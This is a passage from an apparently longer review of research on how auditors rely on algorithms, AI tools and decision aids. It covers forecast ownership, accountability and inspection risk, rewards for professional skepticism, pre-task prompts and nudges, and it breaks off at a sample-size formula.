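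Kotzian and colleagues removed the initial forecast. They asked 138 people, many of them from sales or management accounting, to act as a division's head of finance and report its expected sales growth. Participants saw two forecasts at the same time, 4.2% from the division's regular accountant and 5.9% from either another accountant or an AI. For some participants, the two sources had been equally accurate in the past, while for others the second source had been much more accurate, with errors totaling 7.3 percentage points compared with 16.7 for the regular accountant.

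| Source of the 5.9% forecast | Equally accurate in the past | More accurate in the past |
|---|---|---|
| Another accountant | 4.70% | 4.88% |
| AI | 4.66% | 4.71% |

The table shows the average growth participants reported. Participants in every group leaned toward the regular accountant, but they did not discount the AI significantly more than the other accountant. Kotzian and colleagues conclude that ownership largely explains the aversion in earlier studies.

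This is an inference, because no one in the experiment had a forecast of their own to defend. The researchers could have assigned some participants to make a forecast first, but they instead compared their result with earlier studies that used different people and tasks. With about 35 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate discount for the AI. Even if making a forecast first had changed the result, that wouldn't show that ownership was responsible, because people also know things about their own forecast that they don't know about the algorithm's.

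The argument also applies poorly to auditors. In the Heartland experiment, seniors had no estimate of their own to give up, yet they still discounted the AI system's evidence.

The Düsseldorf study shows that reliance can be poor even without algorithm aversion. By the researchers' standard, participants should have reported 5.9% when the second source had the better record. On average, they moved only 40% of the way from 4.2% to 5.9% when that source was an accountant, and 30% when it was the AI. The better record made little difference, since with equal records they had moved 29% of the way for the accountant and 27% for the AI. Participants were somewhat more likely to notice the better record when it belonged to the accountant, but the evidence is weak.

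### Ownership of a faulty tool

If people favor what they helped to make, they may favor it even when it is wrong. Involving auditors would then replace too much trust in the client with too much trust in the tool. The experiments with auditors can't show whether this happens. Holmstrom did not test a case where the firm's prediction was clearly wrong, and Li and colleagues gave every group the same warning sign, and it deserved follow-up. Kotzian and colleagues varied how accurate the sources had been, but not ownership.

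This risk is greater for estimates than for flags, because an auditor who is attached to a wrong estimate may press the client to replace a correct figure with an incorrect one. An auditor who follows up a false flag out of attachment to a test only wastes some hours.

Ownership of a flagging tool could still be dangerous when the tool misses something. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, auditors who had helped develop the charts opened the underlying figures an average of 2.5 times, compared with 4.4 times for those without charts. Opening them less often did no harm, because one of the charts showed the warning sign. If the charts had left out the non-financial measures, auditors would have had to find the drop in the underlying figures, and those who were proud of their charts might have been less likely to look.

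Researchers could test the objection by adding a version of Holmstrom's warranty case in which the model used repair costs from a product the client no longer sold, so that its prediction was too high and the client's figure was about right. As before, some auditors would choose an input and others would receive one. Choosing would have helped auditors judge the model only if those who chose relied more than the others on the sound prediction, but no more on the faulty one.

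The test would be even harder if the auditor's own choice of input caused the error, because the auditor would then have to admit a mistake to reject the prediction.

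## Accountability, inspection and rewards

An auditor's decision on whether to follow a tool is seldom final. A manager reviews it within weeks, an inspector may examine it a year later, and a court may do so if the client collapses. Auditors are accountable when they expect to have to justify a judgment to someone who can reward or punish them for it. Accountability might make them check a tool's output more carefully, but it might also lead them to pick whichever answer is easiest to defend, even if the evidence supports a different one.

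### Judging the outcome or the process

Under outcome accountability, reviewers judge auditors by how a decision turned out, while under process accountability they judge how the auditors reached it. Suppose a tool flags a journal entry, a senior spends six hours on it, and the entry proves to be in order. A manager who looks only at the outcome would consider the six hours wasted, while one who looks at the process would ask whether the flag justified that much work, given what the senior knew at the start.

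Auditing standards tend to focus on process, since they assess a judgment against the facts known at the time, but performance reviews inside audit firms often don't. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 2021) studies "costly skepticism", meaning appropriate follow-up that uses up time or goodwill but finds no misstatement. An earlier working paper version describes research in which supervisors discouraged costly skepticism even when they agreed it was appropriate. Supervisors still did not reward it when the auditor had obtained approval beforehand or had recorded the reason for the overrun in the budget file.

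Outcomes are a poor measure of how well auditors follow up on flags, because most accounts are close to correct. The working paper cites a study of 160 audit samples in which nearly 60% contained no misstatement. In Brazel and colleagues' first experiment, 26% of the auditors had never detected a material misstatement. An auditor who dismissed every flag would appear right most of the time, and the misstatements they missed might never be discovered.

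Process accountability also has a weakness, because reviewers can judge only the record of an auditor's thinking, and an auditor can produce a good record by following the approved steps. *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance* (Gomaa, Hunton and Rose, 2008) warns of a "check list" mentality in which auditors give up their own judgment for the sake of compliance.

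### Careful thought or a defensible choice

Whether review makes auditors weigh the evidence more carefully probably depends on what they know about the reviewer's preferences. A senior auditor might have a bank's allowance of $40 million and a tool's estimate of $52 million. If the senior doesn't know which figure the partner favors, the best preparation is to look for weaknesses in both. If the partner is known to back the firm's software, the senior can expect little challenge to the tool's figure and spend the time building a case for it.

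*The Effect of Time Pressure, Task Complexity and Litigation Risk*, a paper on auditors' use of decision aids, calls this second kind of thinking "prospective rationality". When people know they may have to defend a decision, they look in advance for the most defensible position, and they may work hard to find it. That effort makes the judgment more accurate only if the most defensible position is also correct.

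A decision aid, such as a formula or program that recommends a judgment, can give auditors a defensible answer. The paper cites research suggesting that judges and jurors treat a firm's decision aid as a standard of performance. When the accounts contain a material misstatement, they assign more blame to an auditor who departed far from the aid, and may see staying close to it as a sign of diligence. Fear of a lawsuit therefore gives auditors a reason to follow the aid whether or not it is right about the client.

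The paper's experiment tested this on 235 seniors and managers from two Big Four firms. They audited a manufacturer's allowance for unpaid customer bills, proposed an adjustment, saw the aid's advice and then proposed a final adjustment. All learned that the aid had been right eight times out of ten. The experiment varied the likelihood and cost of a lawsuit, the time allowed and the complexity of the task. It varied complexity by presenting the same data either in tables or in harder-to-read prose. The table gives the average weight of advice.

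| Source of pressure | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation risk | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Time pressure | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Task complexity | 0.43 | 0.60 |

Auditors under low levels of all three pressures moved 8% of the way toward the aid's advice, compared with 92% for those under high levels of all three. The paper interprets the increase as auditors trying to work more efficiently and judge more accurately. But an aid with that record is wrong two times in ten, and auditors who move 92% of the way toward a wrong figure take on almost all of its error. The experiment never gave auditors faulty advice, so it can't show whether pressure made them more selective.

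Time pressure increased reliance on the aid the most, and it is very unlikely to have encouraged careful thought. Auditors under high time pressure had to finish in well under the average time that colleagues had needed in a pilot. Because these hurried auditors relied more on the aid, a similar increase among auditors who fear a lawsuit is not evidence that they examined the advice more closely.

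Other experiments found effects in the same direction. In a study by Gomaa and colleagues, 118 audit practitioners relied more on an aid's recommendations when either the risk of a lawsuit or the risk of weak client controls was high. When both were high, the risk of a lawsuit made them more conscious of what they could defend in court. The paper on the 235 auditors also cites Boatsman, Moeckel and Pei's 1997 experiment as evidence that auditors rely on aids more when an audit failure would cost more.

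Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, found the opposite. In his experiments on financial incentives, feedback and having to justify decisions, greater pressure to perform lowered reliance on the aid. The later paper attributes the difference to his design, in which participants competed for rewards in a tournament and the aid was right only half the time. People who always follow the same aid get the same score, so anyone who wants to win a tournament has to depart from it somewhere. Whether departing from that aid was a mistake depends on whether participants could be right more than half the time on their own.

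### Inspectors and newer analytics

Auditors may see an approved decision aid as a safe choice, but they are less sure how inspectors will regard evidence from newer analytics. If they expect inspectors to second-guess that evidence, a traditional procedure is easier to defend, and the prospect of inspection will probably discourage them from using the tool.

Cao, Duh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Auditors’ Reliance on Data Analytics under Inspection Risk*, found that whether inspection risk raises or lowers auditors' reliance on analytics depends on how auditors think about their own ability. In an experiment, they prompted some Big Four auditors to adopt a fixed mindset, the belief that a person's ability can't change, and others to adopt a growth mindset, the belief that it can. Higher inspection risk made auditors rely on analytics less after the fixed-mindset prompt and more after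 the growth-mindset prompt.

One plausible reason is that people who think ability is fixed take criticism as a judgment of their competence, so they avoid work that invites it. People who think they can improve have less to fear from an inspector's questions, and preparing for them seems more worthwhile. Given these results, a regulator can't assume that more inspection will consistently raise or lower reliance. The FRC's plan to carry out fewer formal inspections might make some auditors more willing to use analytics and others less willing.

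The finding concerns only how much auditors rely on analytics, so the growth-mindset prompt might leave them just as willing to defend a poor analytic to an inspector.

The auditors' worry about reviewers has some basis. In *Auditing with data and analytics*, Emett, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments in which experienced auditors acted as external reviewers of another team's work. The participants were partners and managers who had reviewed audits for the profession's peer-review program or for their own firms, according to an interview with the researchers in the Journal of Accountancy (*Perceptions about analytics-aided audit quality*, 2020). Those in the first experiment averaged 17 years' experience.

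Half of these reviewers evaluated a traditional procedure and half evaluated one that used analytics. The two procedures supported the same statistical conclusions and gave the same level of assurance, yet reviewers rated the analytics procedure lower in quality. The engagement team had done less manual work for the analytics procedure. Emett and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to an effort heuristic, the habit of judging quality by how much work seems to have gone into something. Mauldin, one of the researchers, noted that reviewers ignored the money and effort firms spend on building the tools.

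In the second experiment, reviewers with an average of 24 years' experience first read one of two speeches. One praised effort and the other praised good execution, roughly working smarter rather than harder. Neither mentioned analytics. Reviewers who read the effort speech rated the analytics procedure lower, as in the first experiment, while those who read the execution speech rated the two procedures about equally.

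The procedures in this experiment gave equal assurance, so they deserved equal ratings. By that standard, the speech about execution improved the reviewers' judgment. It might not help if the analytics procedure were weaker, because a reviewer who has stopped treating low effort as a warning could pass an automated procedure on which the team had done too little. Kaplan concedes that effort generally matters, which is part of why the habit of judging by it is hard to break. Government inspectors might also react differently from the partners and managers in these experiments.

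As long as reviewers mark down work that looks easy, auditors can protect themselves by running manual tests as well as using the tool, even where the tests add no assurance. Emett similarly suggests that firms should expect some pushback if they use analytics only to reach the old level of quality at lower cost. Changing reviewers' views might therefore work better than urging auditors to trust the software, because auditors would lose a sensible reason to avoid it.

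### Rewarding skepticism that finds nothing

In their review of research on monetary incentives, Bonner and Sprinkle (2002) noted that these incentives often fail to improve performance. Rewarding auditors for following up on warnings may therefore be an unreliable remedy, even if they ignore warnings because follow-up harms their evaluations.

Audit firms usually reward auditors with good evaluations, which feed into raises and promotions. In NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021), Brazel describes skepticism as "having the smarts to identify red flags, and the guts to investigate them". Rewards are meant to give auditors the courage to investigate these warning signs in the evidence.

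Brazel and colleagues' first experiment involved 112 audit seniors from an international firm, 110 of whom gave complete answers. In the case, each senior was new to the audit of Madison, a fictional manufacturer. Earlier in the year, the senior had noticed that Madison had changed the assumed useful lives of some of its assets. The senior had done extra work, found nothing wrong, annoyed the client and gone over budget. The manager rated this work either "Met Expectations" or "Exceeded Expectations", and only the higher rating counted as a reward.

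The seniors then tested the sales of Madison's sporting goods unit. Reported sales had grown by 9%, consistent with the other financial figures. Non-financial measures, such as the number of customers and employees, had fallen by 1%, 21% or 41%, which made the red flag minor, moderate or severe. The researchers recorded whether each senior wanted more testing and whether they planned to discuss the mismatch with the manager. The table shows the responses to the severe red flag.

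| Response to the severe red flag | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted more testing | 70% | 44% |
| Planned to tell the manager | 79% | 53% |

Across the three red-flag levels combined, seniors with and without the reward wanted more testing about equally often. Without a reward, the share who did rose from 35% for the minor red flag to 70% for the severe one, but with a reward it stayed roughly level. An experiment that used only one level, or reported only the average, could have missed this loss of sensitivity to the strength of the warning, which matters more for calibration than the overall amount of follow-up.

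The rewarded seniors, like the others, rated the mismatch as larger when it was more severe, so they had noticed the problem. But their ratings no longer predicted whether they would act. Brazel and colleagues argue that the reward came as a lucky surprise. In their view, seniors knew that managers rarely praise follow-up that finds nothing, so they didn't expect a second reward and chose to protect the good evaluation they already had. Consistent with this, rewarded seniors expected the manager to rate their work on sales lower than they rated it themselves.

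The evidence that the reward backfired in this experiment is fairly weak. Each combination of reward and red flag had only about 18 seniors, so a gap between 70% and 44% could be due to chance. The main statistical support is indirect: rewarded seniors thought that such evaluations would rank them higher among their peers, and seniors who expected a higher rank were less likely to want more testing. From this relationship, the researchers estimate that 75% of rewarded seniors would have wanted more testing if they hadn't feared losing their advantage, compared with the 47% who did. But expected rank is so close to the evaluation itself that its effect is hard to separate from that of the reward.

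Later experiments lend some support. *Challenges of encouraging skepticism in financial statement auditors* (2021) describes a second experiment with 36 professional auditors and 52 accounting graduate students. The reward again backfired among the professionals, while students who received it were more likely to follow up. Brazel concludes that auditors learn on the job to see such rewards as luck. Students and auditors differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

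In the third experiment, half of 71 accounting students learned that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism. This produced a larger increase in identifying and investigating red flags. Consistent support is a sensible remedy if one-off rewards backfire because they are surprising, but the experiment tested it on students, for whom a one-off reward had not backfired.

Some evidence from practicing auditors is consistent with this. In the Madison experiment, seniors who said their real managers would reward costly skepticism were more motivated to be skeptical. Among seniors who received no reward in the case, those who reported such managers rated their motivation at 8.53 out of 10, compared with 6.83 for the rest. This is a correlation, and the more motivated seniors might have remembered their managers more favorably. Seniors who reported such managers still tended to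 protect a surprise reward.

To find out which supervisors reward skepticism, Brazel and colleagues asked 127 auditors to evaluate a staff member who had investigated a red flag, overrun the budget and learned that the client had merely moved some operations overseas. Supervisors gave higher ratings if they expected their own superiors to approve, and if they were used to consulting superiors when in doubt. Whether they had been rewarded for skepticism themselves made no difference in this survey. In a release from NC State, however, Brazel reports that auditors who had been rewarded for skepticism were more willing to reward their own staff for it.

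It may be hard to get auditors into the habit of consulting specialists about analytics. *Can Prior Consultations with Specialists Backfire on Auditors?* reports that managers rely less on the solo work of seniors who have consulted specialists, and raises the concern that this will discourage consultation among the auditors who most need to learn from it.

### When most flags are false

The seniors in the Madison case found its single red flag themselves, but an analytics tool can produce hundreds of flags, most of which may be false alarms. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, an experiment with practicing auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) varied how often the tool's flags had proved false and whether auditors received consistent rewards for skepticism.

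Auditors were less skeptical toward the tool's red flags when false positives were more frequent. Consistent rewards, a remedy that Brazel and colleagues had tested on students, raised skepticism among these practicing auditors. But the rewards did not help when the false-positive rate was higher and further investigation was less likely to find a misstatement.

The amount of work involved may explain this limit. In the earlier example of 10,000 journal entries, auditors had to check about 12 flags for each misstatement with the less precise version of the tool, and about 2 with the more precise one. A firm that promises credit for fruitless follow-up therefore has to credit far more hours of it when the tool is less precise. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues accordingly recommend both a culture of consistent rewards and better-calibrated tools. Their results suggest that rewards alone will help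 least where auditors ignore the most flags.

Some of the decline in skepticism may also be reasonable, since auditors with a limited budget should spend less of it on flags that are less likely to be real. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues count greater skepticism as an improvement, so it remains unclear whether rewards help auditors choose the right flags to pursue.

Hong and Shields (2022), in *How Do Reward Versus Penalty Framed Incentives Affect Diagnostic Performance in Auditing?*, used an abstract task to study decisions about whether to investigate further. Participants without audit training saw 100 bags, some of them mislabeled. For each bag, they judged from its appearance how likely the label was to be wrong and chose whether to pay for a test that would reveal the answer. The incentives favored accurate choices rather than more testing, and were framed as rewards for some participants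 and as equivalent penalties for others.

Participants offered rewards tested more bags, but the extra tests were mainly of correctly labeled bags, so they produced more false alarms and caught no more of the mislabeled ones. In signal detection terms, rewards made people more willing to test but no better at choosing what to test. Penalties didn't improve those choices either, although Hong and Shields had predicted that penalties would increase attention and so improve accuracy.

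The experiment used bags, which differ greatly from journal entries, and participants had no tool to advise them. It also compared rewards with penalties rather than with no incentives. Still, it shows how rewards could increase follow-up, the usual measure of success, while all the additional hours went to items that were in order.

### Effort, direction and paperwork

Pressure seems to have its clearest effect on where auditors put their effort. In an experiment summarized in the American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions*, 182 experienced auditors planned the hours for each account. They gave about seven more hours to trade receivables when regulators were likely to inspect that account, even though the risk of misstatement was the same. They also moved hours away from accounts more likely to contain a misstatement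 but less likely to be inspected.

The experiment involved no analytics tool, but auditors could easily treat a tool's flags the same way. If inspectors usually examine revenue, auditors may give a weak flag on revenue more attention than a strong flag on an account that nobody outside the team is likely to review.

*Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* found a similar pattern in real audits at the US operations of the largest firms. Partners can predict when their firm will inspect them and which of their audits it will choose, and their teams concentrate effort on that audit. Effort returns to its earlier level after a favorable result and rises after an unfavorable one. The study found no associated change in the quality of the clients' financial reporting. This observational evidence can't rule out a small benefit, but it doesn't suggest that the extra hours made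 the accounts more reliable.

Whether accountability raises or lowers auditors' reliance on a tool appears to depend on whether they expect a reviewer to accept it. That would explain why fear of a lawsuit led auditors to rely more on an established decision aid, while inspection risk led auditors with a fixed mindset to rely less on analytics. It also fits the house-price experiment, in which people who expected scrutiny gave the algorithm considerable weight before they knew how accurate it was. This explanation is a conjecture because it is based on comparing separate studies with different tools and participants.

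There is less evidence on documentation. Brazel and colleagues point out that follow-up leaves a visible record when it leads to an adjustment, but may leave none that supervisors notice when it finds nothing. They suggest recording fruitless but appropriate work, perhaps in the budget file, so that supervisors can give credit for it. But in earlier research they cite, supervisors withheld rewards even when the budget file contained the explanation, so a better record helps only if supervisors are willing to judge the process.

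None of these experiments showed that accountability made auditors better at telling a tool's sound outputs from its faulty ones. None compared auditors held accountable for their process with auditors held accountable for the outcome when both groups used an AI system. Consistent rewards come closest to process accountability, because the supervisor credits appropriate follow-up regardless of what it finds.

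A firm could go further by having managers grade a senior's decision to pursue or dismiss a flag before anyone knows the result, so that a fruitless search can't count against the senior. Managers would need to grade dismissals too, because seniors who earned credit only for pursuing flags would have a reason to pursue all of them.

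## Prompts and short exercises before the task

Before auditors look at the evidence, an audit firm can ask them to write a paragraph, rank a list or read an instruction. The growth-mindset prompt in the experiment on inspection risk is an example. Such prompts take minutes and leave the tool unchanged, whereas changing how managers and inspectors judge auditors can take years, and the firm controls only part of that change.

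A prompt can improve reliance if it leads auditors to examine the evidence more closely or less defensively. Otherwise it only raises or lowers trust in sound and faulty outputs alike, because it contains no information about whether a particular output is right.

### Writing about one's own strengths

Audit firms now value data and AI skills that many experienced auditors feel they lack. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) argue in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* that this threatens the auditors' self-regard, a state they call disaffirmation. In their account, auditors then see advice that relies heavily on AI as a sign that their expertise is becoming obsolete, and they cope by discounting the advice. The paper proposes self-affirmation as a remedy, in which people first think about something they do well and so have less need to defend themselves.

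The researchers ran two experiments with highly experienced auditors from major firms in the Netherlands. They recruited the auditors at training events and had them work with pen and paper to prevent distractions, according to Gies College of Business.

Participants first ranked their professional skills. They generally ranked analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. Right afterward, they started an audit case, which they had no reason to connect with the writing.

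The case concerned a discount rate, the percentage used to convert future income into a value today. Small changes in the rate can greatly change that value. An asset that pays $10 million a year forever is worth $125 million at 8% but only $100 million at 10%. A valuation specialist pointed out that the rate proposed by the client's managers was aggressive. The specialist's qualifications and conclusion were the same in every version of the case, but the specialist relied more on AI in some versions than in others.

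Auditors who had written about their weakest skills discounted the advice when the specialist relied heavily on AI. They also considered that specialist less competent and the advice lower in quality. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice.

This result could mean that writing about strengths stopped auditors from discounting the advice as they normally do, or that writing about weaknesses made them discount it. To find out which, the second experiment added a group who wrote about what they observed on their commute. Auditors who wrote about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than this neutral group did, so the exercise seems to have raised reliance above its usual level. Stirnkorb, one of the researchers, told the college that the effects "came out really strong", but neither the college's article nor the researchers' summary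 gives the number of participants or the effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much a firm would gain.

Peecher and colleagues suspect that many auditors are already in a disaffirmed state because their firms talk so much about new skills. Consistent with this, a 2025 working paper on the same research, *Coping with changing skill requirements*, reports that without self-affirmation, auditors thought less of specialists who relied more on AI.

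Doubt about the technology may also have contributed to the discount. In a survey by the software company Caseware, which Peecher and colleagues cite, 88% of auditors said that AI tools risk undermining professional judgment. Such doubt can't fully explain the results, because reliance increased after auditors wrote about their own strengths, which didn't make the specialist's AI system any more reliable. At least part of the discount must have come from the auditors' state of mind. But this also means that the increase in reliance wasn't a response to better evidence.

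The advice was sound in every condition, so giving it more weight was always an improvement. Auditors who discounted it were more accepting of the managers' aggressive rate, which is why the researchers describe them as less skeptical. The exercise's effect when advice is faulty would depend on how it works. If it removes defensiveness, affirmed auditors should judge advice on its merits and be able to reject a bad rate. If it just makes them more favorable toward AI, they would accept the bad rate too. Researchers could test this by adding a condition in which the specialist's AI system drew on data from the wrong industry and the client's rate was reasonable.

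The experiments also involved a human specialist who used AI, and the auditors reacted in part by doubting the specialist's competence. The exercise might work differently for auditors who receive an estimate directly from software, because they have no specialist to doubt.

The researchers suggest that firms say "skill building" instead of "upskilling", which can imply that auditors lack expertise. The change seems harmless, but the experiments tested the writing exercise, not the wording. The researchers also stress that affirmation doesn't replace training. An auditor who feels secure but can't follow the specialist's method still has little basis for questioning it.

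### Matching the message to the auditor

Firms can also urge auditors to use analytics. In *Role of Motive and Persuasive Messages in Auditors' Reliance on Data Analytics*, Dharmasiri, Phang and colleagues (2023) found that the best wording depends on what motivates the auditor. They interviewed auditors and then ran an experiment that combined two kinds of motive with more and less forceful messages.

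Auditors with hedonic motives, who seek enjoyment, were more likely to rely on analytics after a less forceful message. The effect was stronger among those more comfortable with technology. Auditors with eudaimonic motives, who aim for personal excellence and purpose, were more likely to rely on analytics after a forceful message. The meaning they found in their job accounted for this effect.

A firm might gently invite auditors to try a new revenue dashboard, or forcefully tell them that they must use it to do the job properly. Auditors who work for enjoyment may resent the order, while those who work for a purpose may take it as a reminder of why the work matters. This explanation is speculative, but a firm that sends everyone the same forceful email would be using the wrong tone for some of its staff. Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest that firms can prime auditors' motives as well as adjust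 the message.

The researchers looked for ways to increase reliance on analytics because, in their view, many auditors fail to use it to its full potential. The tone of an email has nothing to do with whether an analytic suits a particular client. A well-matched message would therefore probably increase reliance on a poor analytic too, unless it also made auditors examine the results more closely.

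### Restoring motivation after automation

Holmstrom and Peters consider how automation affects an auditor's next piece of work. They draw on self-determination theory, which holds that people are motivated when they feel in control of what they do, competent at it and connected to others. Generative AI could weaken all three feelings. An auditor who reviews an AI system's loan analysis instead of preparing one has less say in the result, learns less and has fewer reasons to ask a colleague for help.

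One proposed remedy is to have auditors rank a list of intrinsic reasons for doing their job, which reminds them why they find the work rewarding in itself. It builds on research by Kadous and Zhou, who found that auditors whose intrinsic motivation was more prominent in their minds attended to more kinds of information, thought about it more deeply and considered more relevant evidence.

Holmstrom and Peters set out their plan in a registered report, a study whose design researchers submit for review before collecting data. In the first experiment, some junior auditors analyze a sample of bank loans themselves, while others only document the outcome after seeing a ChatGPT-like tool do most of the analysis. Both groups spend the same total time on the task. They then answer questions about their motivation and take a short test of reflective thinking.

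In the second experiment, more experienced auditors do the same loan task, with or without AI. They then rank either the intrinsic reasons or a list unrelated to auditing before auditing another client's loan-loss allowance without AI. If judgment suffers because auditors lose motivation, ranking the intrinsic reasons should help auditors who used AI more than it helps those who did the loan analysis themselves. The planned sample is 120 auditors per experiment, with 30 in each of the second experiment's four groups.

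The researchers will plant problems in the second client's estimate. Auditors can spot some from a single piece of information, such as market conditions, but must connect several pieces to find others, such as the returns on a type of property and developments in the area where it stands. The number of problems each auditor finds is a better test of judgment than the size of a proposed adjustment, since an auditor who merely becomes more suspicious could propose a larger adjustment without finding any.

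Even so, all the planted problems suggest that the client's estimate is too optimistic, so the case doesn't test whether motivated auditors would accept a sound estimate. It also won't show whether motivation helps auditors catch an AI's mistakes, because the researchers chose a loan task that the AI can complete without human help.

Holmstrom and Peters do not appear to have published any results yet, so their ranking exercise remains untested as a remedy for the effects of automation. They also suggest that if AI leaves auditors feeling less connected to people, firms could make the system seem more human. That might restore some motivation, but it might also make auditors trust the system more than its accuracy justifies.

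### Telling auditors to be more skeptical

The exercises so far are meant to make auditors more receptive or motivated. Other prompts are meant to make them more doubtful, which would be useful if they accept automated outputs too easily. In *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, Peters (2022) predicted that auditors would use cues from automated tools instead of searching carefully for information. His findings supported this, and relying on automation reduced the auditors' skepticism.

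Researchers were studying skepticism prompts before auditors had today's AI tools. IFAC, the global federation of accountancy bodies, published a research summary prepared for the IAASB's December 2015 meeting that includes a section on mindsets and prompts. Nolder and Kadous (2018) warn in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in Mindset and Attitude Theory* that encouraging auditors to demand more evidence may make audits more expensive without making them better.

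As part of their training, some international audit firms measured how skeptical their staff were by nature with a questionnaire, the Hurtt Professional Skepticism Scale. They told staff their scores and urged those with low scores to be more skeptical. *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback* (Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey) tested the score and the prompt separately in an experiment.

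Participants completed the questionnaire and, one week later, examined two simulated confirmation exceptions. Auditors often ask a client's customers to confirm how much they owe, and an exception is a reply that doesn't match the client's books. The mismatch may mean only that a payment was in the mail at year end, or it may mean that the client recorded a sale that never happened.

| What participants received | Skeptical actions | Accuracy of skeptical judgments |
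|---|---|---|
| Score only | Increased | No improvement |
| Prompt only | No change | Improved |
| Score and prompt | Increased | Improved |

Suppose an auditor has ten exceptions, two of which are real misstatements, and has budgeted time to pursue five. If the auditor just becomes more suspicious, they might pursue eight and find more misstatements only by doing more work. If their judgment improves, they might still pursue five but include both misstatements.

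The score did not predict how skeptically participants behaved, so the firms may have been giving staff inaccurate information about themselves. The prompt looks much more promising. Of the prompts in this section, it has the most direct evidence of improving auditors' judgment rather than only changing their general level of trust.

This result calls for caution for two reasons. First, participants' judgments became more accurate, but their actions stayed the same overall. Saiewitz and colleagues interpret this as greater effectiveness with no loss of efficiency, but it could also mean that some participants judged an exception correctly and did not act on it. Second, the task involved customer replies and no AI tool. An auditor can often settle an exception by looking for the payment in the bank records, so an instruction to be skeptical naturally leads to a useful check. A loan-loss estimate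 is harder to check, so the same instruction might only make the auditor uneasy.

The wording of the prompt also matters when a tool and a client disagree. Asking auditors why the tool's output may be wrong could have helped in the IAASB's lumber example, but in the Heartland case it would have given them more reasons to side with the bank. A more balanced prompt would ask for the best reason to doubt the tool, the best reason to doubt the client, and the evidence that would decide between them.

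Other prompts use nudges, which are gentle changes in how a choice is presented. *Enhancing auditors' professional skepticism through nudges* combined a social-norm nudge with a justification nudge and found that nudges increased professional skepticism. In a follow-up experiment with eye tracking, nudged participants paid more visual attention to the audit evidence. Closer reading could help auditors tell a sound output from a faulty one, although people can also look longer at evidence and reach the same wrong conclusion.

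A well-meant prompt can make judgment worse. Altiero, Kang and Peecher (2023) asked auditors to take the perspective of investors, whom audits are supposed to protect, when evaluating audit differences (misstatements that auditors have found but the client has not yet corrected). In one study, prompted auditors were less likely than other auditors to judge a difference material, but only when it did not violate a qualitative criterion, one that can make even a small misstatement important. In a second study, they were less likely to do so when the difference was well above the tolerable amount and did violate such a criterion, although investors would presumably most want those differences corrected. The researchers suggest that auditors used the investor's perspective to support a conclusion they already preferred.

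AI tools could also deliver the prompts. De Silva, Halloluwa and colleagues (2026), in *Skeptical Chatbot*, adapted the language model GPT-4 to ask auditors challenging questions. If a finance chief explains a jump in revenue without any documents, the chatbot advises the auditor to request them and to check whether the client delivered the goods. It did better than the standard GPT-4 on the researchers' own benchmark, which included the detection of red flags and the quality of follow-up questions. The benchmark assessed the chatbot's answers, not what auditors did after reading them. One of the benchmark's model responses is to "maintain skepticism" when there are no discrepancies. Repeating that advice for every clean account would not help an auditor identify which accounts need more work.

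### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Asking auditors to think more carefully may not help them act. *An investigation of the relationship between mindsets and tasks* separates skeptical judgment, such as recognizing that an estimate looks wrong, from skeptical action, such as doing more testing. It links these to a deliberative mindset, in which people are still weighing whether to do something, and an implemental mindset, in which they have decided and are planning how to do it.

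The experiment put participants in either a deliberative or a planning mindset, then tested their judgment and action on an audit task. As the theory predicted, deliberation helped with judgment and planning helped with action. A prompt to deliberate could therefore help auditors see a problem but make them slower to act on it.

Auditors who fail to follow up have often noticed the warning, as in the experiments on inherited charts and surprise rewards. Asking these auditors to deliberate would probably have done little good. They might have benefited more from a prompt to decide what to test, who would do it and when.

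A deliberation prompt seems better suited to auditors who accept a faulty estimate because nothing about it seemed odd. Firms could use both prompts, asking auditors to weigh the evidence before they reach a view and to plan their next steps afterward.

### How long a prompt lasts

In the self-affirmation experiments, auditors started the case as soon as they finished writing. Holmstrom and Peters also plan to give their motivation prompt immediately before the task that measures judgment. In the experiment by Saiewitz and colleagues, a week passed between the questionnaire and the audit task, but the researchers varied what participants received, not how long they waited after the prompt. None of these designs can show how quickly an effect fades.

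Auditing a loan-loss allowance can take weeks. An auditor who writes about their strengths on Monday may not see the specialist's report until Thursday, or argue about it with the client until the following month. To measure how long the exercise's effect lasts, researchers could have different groups do it an hour, a week or a month before working on the same case.

A firm could repeat the exercise, but auditors may come to treat writing about their strengths as another form to fill in. The firm could instead put the prompt into material that auditors already use. *Nudging auditors' unconscious to improve performance on an accounting estimate task* describes an experiment of this kind with 58 experienced auditors from three Big Four firms. Following a recommendation by Nolder and Kadous, the researchers added skeptical language to a decision aid, such as a firm's guidance on how to perform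 a procedure. Auditors would then see the prompt whenever they did the work, though they might eventually stop noticing it.

Some prompts may also become less necessary over time. Holmstrom and Peters expect that the effects of generative AI on auditors could weaken as its novelty wears off. The threat that Peecher and colleagues describe may also weaken, because it depends on auditors ranking data and IT skills among their weakest. Auditors who have worked with AI since their first year may rank those skills much higher. They would then be less defensive to begin with, so writing about their strengths would have less effect.

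## Designing the tool and the order of work

A prompt before the task can lose its effect or go unread, but auditors encounter a step built into the software every time they use it. Firms can choose what auditors see first, what the software fills in for them, what they have to write down, and whether the tool presents answers or questions. But auditors can use each of these features without thinking, as researchers found with simpler decision aids.

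### Working backward to a preferred answer

Auditors often test a sample of the items in an account rather than all of them. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, publishes a decision aid for choosing the size of the sample:

sample size = (recorded value of the account / tolerable misstatement) × assurance factor

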